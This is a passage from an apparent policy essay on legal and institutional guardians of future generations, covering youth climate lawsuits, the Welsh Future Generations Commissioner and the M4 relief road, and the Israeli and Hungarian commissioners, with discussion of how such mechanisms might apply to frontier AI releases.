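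They would have more trouble checking the probability. Climate economists can compare parts of their models with temperature records, harvests and death rates, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes. Yet an error in the probability matters just as much. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $100 trillion.

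## Climate cases brought by young people and small states

The social cost of carbon protected future people only while officials chose to use it. A lawsuit can force a government to answer a complaint it would rather ignore, and a court order does not lapse when a new president takes office. People have brought roughly 3,000 climate cases since the late 1980s, according to *Let Courts Decide*, a report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. In some of the best-known cases, the claimants said they were acting for future generations as well as themselves.

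### Why unborn people rarely have standing

Before a court considers whether a government has broken the law, it asks whether the claimant has standing to bring the claim. In US federal courts, the claimant must show an injury of her own, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a realistic prospect that a court order would help. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, asks whether the claimant is a "victim" of a violation of her rights. Both rules exclude complaints that anyone could bring on the public's behalf, so that people who lose a political argument can't simply restart it in court.

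Someone who will be born in 2090 has suffered no injury, cannot instruct a lawyer and, in most legal systems, has no rights yet. A government can still have a duty that benefits her. Germany's constitution, for example, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. But the German Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) that the unborn do not yet have rights that anyone could assert in court. The duty is like Anthropic's purpose trust, which has an aim but no beneficiary who can sue. A living claimant therefore has to bring the case, and judges have allowed this on several grounds.

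### Children suing for "generations yet unborn"

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, asked a court to cancel every timber licence in the country. According to the Asian Development Bank's *Juan Antonio, Anna Rosario and Jose Alfonso Oposa*, they argued that logging would leave the Philippines without forests within ten years. The Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Oposa vs. Factoran* records that they also said they represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn".

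A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 1993 the Supreme Court reinstated it and accepted that the children could sue for later generations. The judges reasoned that each generation has a responsibility to the next to preserve nature. According to ESCR-Net's summary of the ruling, *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al*, the children were carrying out that responsibility by asserting their own right to a sound environment.

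No other court discussed here has gone as far on standing. But the children expected to live through the deforestation themselves and could have sued on their own behalf, so the judges didn't have to decide whether someone with nothing personal at stake could represent the unborn.

The ruling cancelled no licences. It sent the case back for trial, and the children did not pursue it. The number of licences later fell sharply, but the government had begun reducing it before the ruling. The clearest lasting effect is on procedure. Since 2010, Philippine court rules have allowed any citizen to bring an environmental case on behalf of others, including generations yet unborn.

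### Germany's carbon budget

Germany's 2019 climate law required the country to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but set no targets for later years. Several groups challenged it, including German children and young adults, among them the activist Luisa Neubauer, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal.

The German claimants won with an argument about their own future freedom, and that argument relies on a carbon budget. Global warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a temperature limit implies a maximum total. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes and have a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C. For 2°C, the figure was 1,170 billion tonnes. The German government's expert advisers chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share based on its 1.1% of the world's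 population. This left the country 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.

The law allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which about 88% would be carbon dioxide:

7 billion × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 billion tonnes used by 2030

6.7 billion − 6.2 billion = 0.5 billion tonnes left

At the average rate the law allowed, Germany would emit that remainder in about a year. A claimant who was 15 at the time of the ruling would then be in her mid-twenties, and the state might have to restrict how she travelled, heated her home and earned a living. Nobody can yet remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale, so a lawsuit in 2031 would come too late. The judges held that the law already threatened her freedom and that she could sue at once.

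A young claimant who sues only for herself avoids the non-identity problem, because she already exists and the law she is challenging will leave her worse off. But her case covers only her own lifetime. People alive in 2150 benefit only if their interests happen to match hers.

The judges did not find the limits up to 2030 unlawful. They would not treat 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact legal limit, because uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could by itself move the global budget by 400 billion tonnes in either direction, almost as much as the whole budget for 1.5°C. They only ordered parliament to set out, by the end of 2022, reductions for the period after 2030. Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, considers this a rather limited order after such progressive reasoning.

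Germany's parliament went further than the court required. Within three months it raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, as International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports. Some ministers welcomed the ruling because it helped them win support for deeper cuts. A later government reversed parts of the new law in 2024, and Neubauer has gone back to court with environmental groups and about 55,000 other people.

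The claimants in Bangladesh and Nepal gained much less. They would never live under German restrictions, so the argument about freedom did not apply to them. The judges left open whether Germany must protect people abroad from its emissions, but found that Germany had done enough to meet any such duty. They did not accept Germany's small share of the world's emissions, about 2%, as an excuse. Every country could make a similar excuse, and each one that did would give the others a reason to stop cooperating.

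### Older women in Switzerland

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which brings heatwaves that are especially dangerous at their age. The court rejected the four women's claims but allowed the association's.

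Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so the judges worried that a generous rule on who could bring a case would let almost anyone in Europe ask courts to rewrite climate policy. They also worried that a strict rule could leave people with no remedy even when a government had plainly failed them. They required individuals to face especially intense exposure to the harm and have a pressing need for personal protection. None of the four women met this standard.

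An association can sue if it is lawfully established, exists to defend the human rights of the people affected, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any member could have sued alone. *Climate Change Litigation and the Boundaries of Victim Status* calls the result paradoxical and notes that a suitable association may not always be available.

The judges let associations bring cases partly because future generations, who will suffer most from climate change, have no part in today's decisions, and elected politicians may favour short-term interests. But the judges said a state's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights extend only to people alive now and within its jurisdiction.

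The association won. The judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a carbon budget or any equivalent limit on national emissions. They also found that Swiss courts had not given the association's claim a proper hearing. They let Switzerland choose its own remedies, under the supervision of a committee of European governments. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The committee was not satisfied, and in March 2025 it asked for more information, including about the carbon budget.

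On the day of the Swiss ruling, the same judges dismissed a complaint by six young people in Portugal against their own country and 32 others. The judges found that the other governments had no jurisdiction over people living in Portugal, and that the six had not tried the Portuguese courts first. A non-user who complained about a foreign government's failure to regulate an AI developer would face the same objection about jurisdiction.

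### Montana and the failure of Juliana

Sixteen young people aged 2 to 18 sued the US state of Montana in 2020. State agencies had to review the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines, but a law barred them from considering greenhouse gases. The young people relied on Montana's constitution, which requires the state to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations".

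In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), the Montana Supreme Court ruled that this right includes a stable climate and struck down the ban. The one dissenting judge objected that the claimants' stories were no different from those of other Montanans. The majority replied that, if this prevented people from suing, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". A concrete harm can give someone standing even if many others share it.

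Montana argued that its emissions were too small to affect the global climate. The majority answered that the injury was the violation of a constitutional right, which they could remedy by striking down the ban, whatever happened to global temperatures.

That approach made the case easier to win but limited what the young people could gain from it. The trial court had already refused to order the state to write a plan to cut emissions. After the ruling, the Montana Legislature's *SB 221* (2025) replaced the ban with greenhouse gas assessments. These cover only fossil fuel activities and are meant to inform decisions rather than limit emissions, according to Chambers and Partners, a guide to law firms.

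Thirteen of the 16 claimants asked Montana's highest court to enforce their earlier win against the new laws, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Montana Youth Who Won Landmark Climate Case Push For Court Enforcement*. In December 2025 the court declined to hear them directly. The claimants had waited seven months after the laws took effect and had not shown why they couldn't start in a lower court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Montana Top Court Declines Youth Climate Challenges to State Law* (2025).

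In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in 2015, 21 young people asked a federal court to order the national government to plan an end to fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that climate change had injured some of them and that federal policies were probably a substantial cause, but it ruled two to one that judges had no power to design and supervise such a plan. The plaintiffs narrowed their demands, but the appeals court again ordered the case dismissed in 2024. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025, ending the case after almost a decade without a trial.

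KFF Health News reports that another group then challenged three of President Trump's energy orders, hoping the Montana victory would help them. A federal judge dismissed that case in October 2025.

State courts have been more useful, partly because some state constitutions include environmental rights that the federal one lacks. The law review article *Breakthrough Climate Constitutionalism?* also discusses a Hawaii case that 13 young people settled in 2024. The state agreed to plan for zero-emission transport by 2045.

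### Vanuatu and the International Court of Justice

A government can also go to court for its people. Vanuatu, a Pacific island country of about 330,000 people, has tiny emissions but is highly vulnerable to rising seas and stronger storms. In 2019 law students from the region began campaigning for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Vanuatu's government took up the idea and gathered support from more than 130 countries. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the court what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are if they fail.

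Asking the court for an opinion had a big advantage for a small country, because it did not require the large emitters' consent. In an ordinary case between states, the court can act only if both have accepted its authority, and a large emitter can refuse.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice said unanimously that every state must use the means available to it to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state doesn't have to guarantee success, but it must take proper care, which includes regulating private companies. Pollution by other countries is no defence. A state that breaks its obligations must stop, and may owe compensation if an injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage.

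The judges were more cautious about future generations. They said states should consider the interests of future people when they interpret and carry out their existing duties. But they did not give future people, or anyone representing them, a separate right they could enforce.

The opinion is not binding, and International IDEA warns that governments can resist or dilute even landmark rulings. Its most immediate use is in other lawsuits. Udell and Tan (2026) argue in *Litigation Note on Government Framework Cases* that it could significantly help people who challenge their governments' emissions targets.

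### What a claim about a frontier model would need

Suppose people outside the United States want to stop an American developer from releasing a model that might help someone start an epidemic. They could sue the developer, or sue a government for failing to regulate it.

A claim against a company usually depends on the company's share of the danger. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over a glacial lake that threatened to flood his home. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protection because it had produced about 0.47% of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 a German appeal court accepted that a company could in principle be liable for climate damage abroad, but dismissed his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%.

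Nobody can calculate an AI developer's share of risk the way they can calculate a share of carbon emissions. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the same total, but AI risks overlap, so if two developers' models offer the same dangerous help, each developer could blame the other.

A claim against a government that could regulate both developers largely avoids this problem. At the European Court of Human Rights, it is enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. Claimants do not have to prove that the harm would not have happened "but for" the government's failure. Restricting both models would pass that test. However, if an equally capable model were free to download from another country, restricting the domestic ones might make little difference.

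The causal link would also be harder to prove. In the climate cases, judges relied on IPCC findings that the defendant governments did not seriously dispute. There is no comparable agreement on how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, and the developer often holds the best evidence. A developer's own risk reports could help claimants, particularly if the developer had released a model that exceeded the limits it had published. The German judges similarly held parliament to the temperature target in its own law.

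Claimants would also have to prove a harm that had not yet happened, since a court can do little for them after a pandemic. Judges sometimes act on a risk. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that the environmental group NRDC had standing to challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer, though NRDC lost the case. The rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of developing skin cancer, so two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would probably fall ill.

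The release described earlier, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1 billion people, gives each person a 1 in 8,000 chance of death, which is 25 times the earlier figure of 1 in 200,000. Among an association's half a million members, that is about 63 expected deaths. But the deaths would all come from one event, so there is a 99.9% chance that no member would die. A judge who looked at each person's risk might grant standing, while one who required that some members would probably be harmed might refuse. Under the European judges' test, an association would have a better chance than an individual, who could not easily show the required exceptional exposure because everyone faces the same risk.

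The Montana case may be the easiest to copy, because the young people showed that a law stopped officials from considering climate damage and did not have to prove how much damage any project would do. If a government barred its AI regulator from considering deaths abroad or diffuse harms, claimants could make a similar argument without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They would still need a suitable right. Many constitutions protect life, but few have a provision as strong as Montana's, and foreigners may not be able to rely on it.

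Litigation is also slow. *Held* took almost five years from filing to final judgment, while Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 69 days apart. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster, but usually only on strong evidence of imminent harm. Litigation is therefore better suited to changing the rules for every release than to stopping a particular one.

A country hit by an epidemic engineered with the help of an AI model could try to bring an international claim against a state that failed to regulate the model. States had a duty to prevent serious environmental harm to their neighbours long before anyone applied it to the climate. The country could argue that this duty also covers AI models, but no court has decided whether it does.

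Nobody appears to have sued on behalf of future people, or of non-users exposed to a possible catastrophe, to stop or restrict the release of a frontier model, though a recent filing in a lower court could have escaped notice. Non-users have sued over harm that has already happened. In December 2025, the estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. The estate can point to a specific victim, a specific user and a record of his conversations.

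## The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

The Future Generations Commissioner is, by law, a guardian of the interests of future generations in Wales. The commissioner can object before a government makes its decision, whereas a climate lawsuit usually starts afterwards. The office has been running since 2016, while Israel and Hungary abolished similar ones after a few years.

### Seven goals and 55 public bodies

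The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for the country: a prosperous Wales, a resilient one (mostly meaning healthy ecosystems), a healthier one, a more equal one, cohesive communities, a thriving culture and Welsh language, and a globally responsible Wales. The last goal gives people abroad a small place in Welsh law, because a public body trying to improve life in Wales must consider whether it could also benefit the rest of the world.

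The act covers 55 public bodies, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh parliament (the Senedd). These bodies include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, fire authorities and the national museum. Each body chooses its own objectives, explains publicly how they will contribute to the goals, acts on those objectives and reports its progress every year.

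The act doesn't tell a council how many homes to build or a health board how many nurses to hire. It asks them to make decisions in a certain way, using five "ways of working":

- long-term: balance present needs against the ability to meet later ones
- prevention: act to stop problems occurring or getting worse
- integration: consider how one objective affects the goals and other bodies' objectives
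- collaboration: work with others who could help
- involvement: include people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area

The Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her. The commissioner's term is longer than the Senedd's, so a new government often inherits a commissioner it did not choose.

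### What "all reasonable steps" means

The commissioner can advise public bodies, carry out research and make recommendations. In the year before each Senedd election, the commissioner must publish a report on public bodies' progress. The commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a section 20 review, an investigation of how well public bodies are protecting future generations' ability to meet their needs. Howe carried out two, one on how public bodies buy goods and services and one on how the Welsh Government applies the act. In July 2026 Walker announced a third, on energy policy, as Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reports.

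The act requires a public body to take "all reasonable steps" to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it decides that it has a good reason not to or chooses to deal with the same problem differently. Either way, it must publish its response. A health board that thinks it can't afford a recommendation can therefore refuse it, but it has to say so publicly, and journalists and opposition politicians can question its explanation. ISO's risk management guideline, by comparison, does not oblige a company to explain why it rejected a stakeholder's advice.

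The Auditor General for Wales must separately examine, at least once between elections, whether each public body has set and pursued its objectives as the act requires. The auditor must take into account any recommendations from the commissioner.

The commissioner cannot veto a project, cancel a contract or fine anyone. The act also places no duties on private companies. If a company wants to build a data centre, the commissioner can advise the council that considers the planning application, but has no power over the company.

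### The M4 relief road

The M4 motorway is badly congested around Newport, in south-east Wales. In 2014 the Welsh Government proposed the Black Route, a 14-mile motorway south of the city. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a network of wetlands that includes several legally protected sites.

Howe raised concerns with the responsible minister in June 2016, a few months after the act came into force. In February 2017 she gave evidence to the public inquiry into the road. In *Proof of evidence*, Howe (2017) argued that the act applied to how ministers reached their decision as well as to the road itself, and that they should aim to contribute as much as possible to all seven goals. She argued that a road that helped the economy at the expense of the other goals would not be enough.

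In a later letter to the inquiry, Howe wrote that she was addressing ministers' legal duties "independent of any preference or view" about the motorway, but after the decision she described the Black Route as "a short-term, 20th century solution" (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). It is hard to keep checking procedure separate from judging the project, because a guardian who only checks procedure may have to accept a harmful project that followed the rules. But a guardian who opposes particular projects starts to look like any other campaigner.

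In its closing submission to the inquiry, the government called her suggestion that the road conflicted with the act "wholly unwarranted", the transport journalist Rhodri Clark reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (2018).

The inspector who ran the inquiry sided with the government, finding a "compelling case" for the road and concluding it would probably be good value for money. He also thought that new wetland created to replace what was lost would leave the Levels larger and in better condition in the medium term. He considered 28 alternatives objectors suggested and found only one worth pursuing, an extra slip road at a service station.

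On 4 June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to approve the road. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) gives his two reasons as cost and the permanent harm to the Gwent Levels. The cost had reached £1.57 billion in 2019 prices. Drakeford did not dispute that the road was good value, but his cabinet thought that paying for it would do unacceptable damage to other priorities. He also gave more weight than the inspector had to the harm to the Levels, and would have refused the road on that ground even if the government could have afforded it. By then the government had spent £114 million on developing the scheme.

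Howe praised the government's "brave decision" to cancel the road, but the cancellation did not settle their disagreement over what the act required. Less than three weeks later, she was arranging a meeting with the government about what *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) called fundamental differences in how they interpreted the law.

### The road returns in 2026

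The dispute resumed in October 2026, under a government led by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. On 6 October, before an announcement about the M4, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). He pointed to that summer's extreme heat and wildfires.

Later that day ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road*, 2026). They did not want to revive the Black Route, which the responsible minister did not consider "a credible option" (Swansea Bay News, *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises ‘balanced package’*). Walker replied that the government's transport plans must pass a "future generations test" (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations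 Commissioner for Wales says Welsh Government transport plans must pass*, 2026).

Labour, which had cancelled the road while in power, tabled a Senedd motion on 21 October that called the new government's plans "inadequate" and asked for work on a relief road to begin, according to Groves (2026), in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*. Ken Skates, the party's Welsh leader, who had been transport minister when Drakeford refused the scheme, told the BBC there was "no other option on the table". Ames (2026), in *Newport M4 congestion*, a critical blog post, replies that this is partly because the government's review had excluded demand management (measures to reduce traffic) before it began.

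This argument could take place only because nobody had built the road yet. Building a motorway across a wetland is much harder to undo than cancelling one. After a cancellation, a later government can still build the road, though it may have to pay more and drivers sit in traffic in the meantime. The difference is smaller if the inspector was right about the replacement habitat, but if he was wrong, future people would have had to live with the result.

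### Who gets the credit

Howe opposed the M4 road for three years before First Minister Drakeford cancelled it, but this does not show that she changed the outcome. Drakeford regarded cost and environmental damage as each enough to stop the scheme, so even if Howe persuaded him to care more about the Gwent Levels, the road would have failed on cost without her. Proving her influence on the outcome would require evidence that she also changed his mind about the budget, or that he would have found the money if he had been less worried about the wetlands.

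Other things had changed too. Carwyn Jones, who had been expected to make the decision, stepped down as First Minister in December 2018. The Welsh Government declared a climate emergency a few weeks before Drakeford's announcement, and environmental groups had fought the road for years. Howe may well have strengthened their case by giving it a legal basis, but her influence can't be separated from theirs.

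In June 2021 the Welsh Government paused all new road-building projects. In *Welsh Government to Pause New Road Building*, Howe (2021) presented the pause as a response to her 2020 report, which had recommended that ministers stop prioritising new roads. The order of events fits her account, although she was assessing her own work.

The clearest example is a much smaller decision. In a government statement, Hutt (2025), then social justice minister, reported that a colleague had widened a series of summits about rivers to cover water quality more generally, "building on advice from the Commissioner". The credit came from the government that made the decision, which had less reason than the commissioner to exaggerate his role.

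To provide better evidence of the office's influence, the commissioner could publish each recommendation alongside the public body's position at the time, and the auditor could ask officials a year later what they had changed and why. Influence over a decision as large as the M4 would still be difficult to prove, but these records would show whether the office regularly changed smaller decisions.

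### Fifty recommendations

Walker's *Future Generations Report 2025* made 50 recommendations. In July 2025, Hutt thanked him for a "thorough, robust and informed report" and promised that ministers would look at each recommendation in more detail that autumn. Much of her initial response described existing government policies. For example, she welcomed the report's support for making Wales the first "Marmot Nation", a plan the health minister had announced in March to work with public health expert Michael Marmot's institute on reducing health inequalities. A recommendation like this can help a policy survive, but it isn't evidence that the commissioner caused the policy.

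Hutt called prevention a key priority in the health service's planning for 2025 to 2028 and wrote that the service was expected to show a shift towards preventive care. Her section on health did not mention ring-fenced funding, which ministers cannot move to other uses. The benefits of preventing illness often come after the next election, while patients waiting for an operation want it now. Without protected funding, prevention has to compete for money with these immediate demands in every budget. But a ring-fence would stop ministers from moving money in an emergency, and they would have to agree on which spending counts as preventive.

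Hutt wrote that the act had "transformed" how public bodies prioritise the well-being of people and the planet. But Walker told the BBC that he was "frustrated at progress", and the audit office warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change" (BBC, *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*).

They may have been looking at different things. Hutt's evidence included changes in how public bodies work, such as new sustainability teams and new ways of making decisions. A public body can make many such changes and still spend most of its budget much as before. The internal changes were also incomplete. In 2023 the Welsh Government drew up a plan of about 50 actions to improve how its own staff used the act. By May 2024 it had completed 18 and made another 15 part of its normal work, leaving 17 unfinished nine years after the act became law.

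The commissioner's office also reports its own successes. Since the 2025 report, every Public Services Board (a local partnership of councils, health boards and other services) has committed to planning for climate resilience, according to Future Generations Wales' *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*. These commitments are an early step, and nobody can yet tell whether they will keep any homes from flooding.

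Hutt accepted that the act needed a proper evaluation, and a research fellow was already working on the first stage. That evaluation will face the same difficulty as the M4 case on a larger scale, because there is no Wales without the act to compare against.

### The call to pause data centres

On 21 November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until the country had national guidance and safeguards. Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that he also wanted decisions about the data centres to follow the 2015 act.

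Part of his case concerns how effects add up. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* lists proposals for two sites in Cardiff of 148 and 150 megawatts, one of 200 in Newport, one of about 600 in Bridgend and one of 349 on Anglesey:

148 + 150 + 200 + 600 + 349 = 1,447 megawatts

A councillor considering the smaller Cardiff site sees only about a tenth of this total. The total is close to the 1,500 megawatts of locally owned renewable capacity the Welsh Government aims to have by 2035, and wind and solar farms produce well below their full capacity most of the time. AI developers have the same problem when each considers only the marginal risk of its own model. A national plan would let someone consider the total before approving individual sites.

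Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (2026) reports that CPRW, a charity that protects the Welsh countryside, backed the pause on new data centres until their combined effect on the environment had been fully assessed. The environmental group Friends of the Earth was already running a petition for a moratorium, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026), which asks the government to explain why the country needs data centres and how many it can support while meeting its climate and nature targets. The petition also raises water use, air pollution and extreme heat.

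One argument against a pause is that data centres can bring investment and jobs. The UK government has set up two zones in Wales to attract them. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told parliament in September that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). He said he understood people's concerns but thought data centres could be a "magnet" for investment.

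Earlier in November, the Welsh Government had taken over the decision on a large data centre in Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to consider it. *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) describes opponents celebrating. This intervention and Burnham's statement both came before Walker's call, so neither was a reply to him. But the Cardiff case shows that Welsh ministers can intervene in individual projects without agreeing to a general pause.

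Walker's call concerns the electricity, water and land that AI uses in Wales. It would not affect whether a company releases a dangerous model, because the company could train and run the model elsewhere. Future Generations Wales organises its work around climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, the economy, food, and how public bodies apply the act. Catastrophic risk from AI models is not among these priorities, and none of the three section 20 reviews has been about it. An epidemic started with a model's help would harm future people in Wales much more than a badly sited data centre, but Welsh public bodies have planning powers over data centres and very little power over model developers. It makes sense for a commissioner with no authority over companies to focus on decisions that public bodies control.

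### Finding out what future people need

Nobody can ask people born in 2090 what they think of a motorway, but the act makes this less of an obstacle by referring mostly to their *needs*. A commissioner can be fairly confident that they will need clean water, working ecosystems and protection from floods, without having to guess whether they will enjoy driving. Kumar similarly argues that we can know some of the interests of whoever lives in 2150 without knowing who they will be.

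The commissioner has some information to work from. Within a year of each Senedd election, the Welsh Government must publish a report on likely social, economic, environmental and cultural trends, and the commissioner must take it into account in his report. Public Services Boards assess well-being in their areas, and ministers have set 50 national indicators with milestones for later years. The commissioner can also commission research and consult living people, including children who will be alive for much of the period in question.

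A commissioner can learn from trends and indicators that Wales will be hotter or that its population will be older, but these are less useful when needs conflict. Newport's future residents may need both a strong economy and a healthy wetland, and the seven goals do not specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The inspector and Drakeford read the same evidence about the M4 and reached opposite conclusions, and someone could have argued for either conclusion in the name of future generations.

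A commissioner in this position can at least be open about his reasoning. He could publish the assumptions behind his advice, say which would change his mind if they proved wrong, and give extra weight to harms that later generations could not reverse. People who disagree would then have something specific to challenge. Being open would make it harder for him to pass off his own preferences as those of future people, though his account of their interests could still be wrong.

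### A commissioner for frontier AI

Walker could already have some influence over frontier AI through public spending. Welsh health boards and councils buy software, and the commissioner can examine how they do it, as Howe did in her review of procurement. Walker could recommend that they buy AI products only from developers that publish an adequate risk assessment, including risks to people who don't use the model. A public body that refused would have to explain why. Wales is a small customer, though, so a large developer could afford to lose its business unless other countries adopted the same condition.

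A national commissioner with authority over developers would need a different law. The act works partly because public bodies have to answer the commissioner's recommendations, so a law on AI would have to place the same duty on companies and require the answer before release. The commissioner would also need access to test results early enough to use them. Howe first wrote to ministers three years before the M4 decision, whereas Anthropic's recent releases have been weeks apart. Even a short deadline for a company's reply would take up much of that time, so the commissioner would have to start work well before a model was finished.

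In the M4 inquiry, an inspector heard from supporters and opponents of the road and published his conclusions, so when Drakeford overruled him, everyone could see where they disagreed. Howe did not have to rely on the government's own account of the evidence. Decisions about frontier models mostly lack such an inquiry. A commissioner for frontier AI would be in a much stronger position if an independent inspector held one into how much risk developers may impose, and if an executive who wanted to accept more risk had to say publicly which of the inspector's findings she rejected.

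## Offices for future generations in Israel and Hungary

Israel and Hungary had earlier offices with stronger powers than the Welsh commissioner, who can criticise a decision but cannot delay it. Israel's commissioner could slow bills in parliament, and Hungary's could take polluters and public authorities to court. Israel left its post empty after one five-year term, and Hungary turned its independent commissioner into a deputy after less than four years.

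### How Israel's commissioner could delay a law

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created the Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge who had been the legal adviser to a Knesset committee. His remit covered twelve areas, including the environment, health, education and the economy.

The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, the office's own account of its work, describes how the commissioner reviewed bills. Parliamentary staff sent him every bill, and he decided which ones particularly mattered to future generations. The chair of the relevant committee then had to invite him to the debate and agree its timing with him, so that he had reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion. Members received a summary of that opinion with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local councils and state companies,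 but a minister could refuse if releasing them might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety.

The commissioner had no vote and no veto, but he could delay a bill because the law gave him "reasonable time" to study it and set no maximum. If the government had to pass a bill by 31 December and he asked in mid-December for three weeks to study it, the committee chair could miss the deadline, ignore his legal right or offer him a change to the bill. The procedure allowed such bargains, since he did not have to submit an opinion if the committee had agreed changes with him.

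Krajnyák (2023) calls this an informal veto in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman*, which compares offices for future generations. She reports that Shoham claimed the right to give an informed opinion even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a certain date.

Shoham later counted 273 interventions in five years, 93 of them on bills. He said he usually asked for amendments and seldom opposed a whole bill. He also said his office had started the move in parliament to raise the retirement age, and had won a fight over 45 billion shekels to ensure that Israel Railways' assets paid for developing the railway. Both claims are his own, but he made the one about the railway in front of the coalition's chairman, who was trying to abolish his office, and nobody at the meeting disputed it.

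### An empty post

That meeting took place on 30 October 2006, days before Shoham's term ended. The coalition chairman, Avigdor Yitzhaki, had proposed a bill to abolish the post and wanted to skip the usual 45-day wait before a first vote. He argued that if parliament appointed a new commissioner first, it could not reconsider the office for five years. The Knesset House Committee agreed by 15 votes to 4, according to its minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006).

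Members gave conflicting reasons. Yitzhaki said the office would cost 5 million shekels the following year and produced too little for the money. Shoham put the cost at 2.3 million, for six posts including his own. The Speaker, Dalia Itzik, called the cost intolerable and said she had not received a single paper from the office. She wanted parliament's lawyers and researchers to do its work. Shelly Yachimovich, who opposed the bill, thought the real problem was that the commissioner had too little authority, because members could ignore him. Zehava Gal-On, who also opposed it, said people in the coalition disliked his work on the budget.

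Nobody replaced Shoham. The Speaker was responsible for starting the search for a successor but had not done so, which ended the office's work without a vote to repeal the law. Krajnyák dates the abolition to 2007, but the post was still in the law in November 2010, when the same committee voted 4–1 to advance another repeal bill. In the minutes of that debate, the Knesset House Committee's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), Moshe Gafni, one of the bill's sponsors, concedes that parliament was breaking its own law.

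By then the argument was mostly about democracy. Yariv Levin, the other sponsor, was happy to receive data about the future but objected to an appointed official drawing conclusions from it. He said he could argue with another elected member as an equal, but not with "the oracle of Delphi". A politician would be at a disadvantage in a public disagreement with someone who claimed to speak for future generations, even though the commissioner had brought his own opinions to the job.

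Shoham offered to give up the power to delay bills, but Levin still wanted the office gone, so by 2010 removing that power would not have been enough to save it. A 2023 private member's bill in the Knesset, *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים*, tried to answer Levin's objection by proposing a council for future generations whose head would describe the range of likely consequences without taking a position.

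### Hungary's commissioner goes to court

Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in December 2007 to create a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, after years of campaigning by the civic group Protect the Future. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, in May 2008. Electing a commissioner, or removing one before the end of the six-year term, required a vote of two-thirds of the members.

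Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, explains how the office worked. She was one of its legal advisers, so her favourable verdict calls for some caution, but she also reports its failures. Anyone could complain to the commissioner about environmental harm. His staff of 35, including 19 lawyers, could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission. His investigations usually ended in non-binding recommendations.

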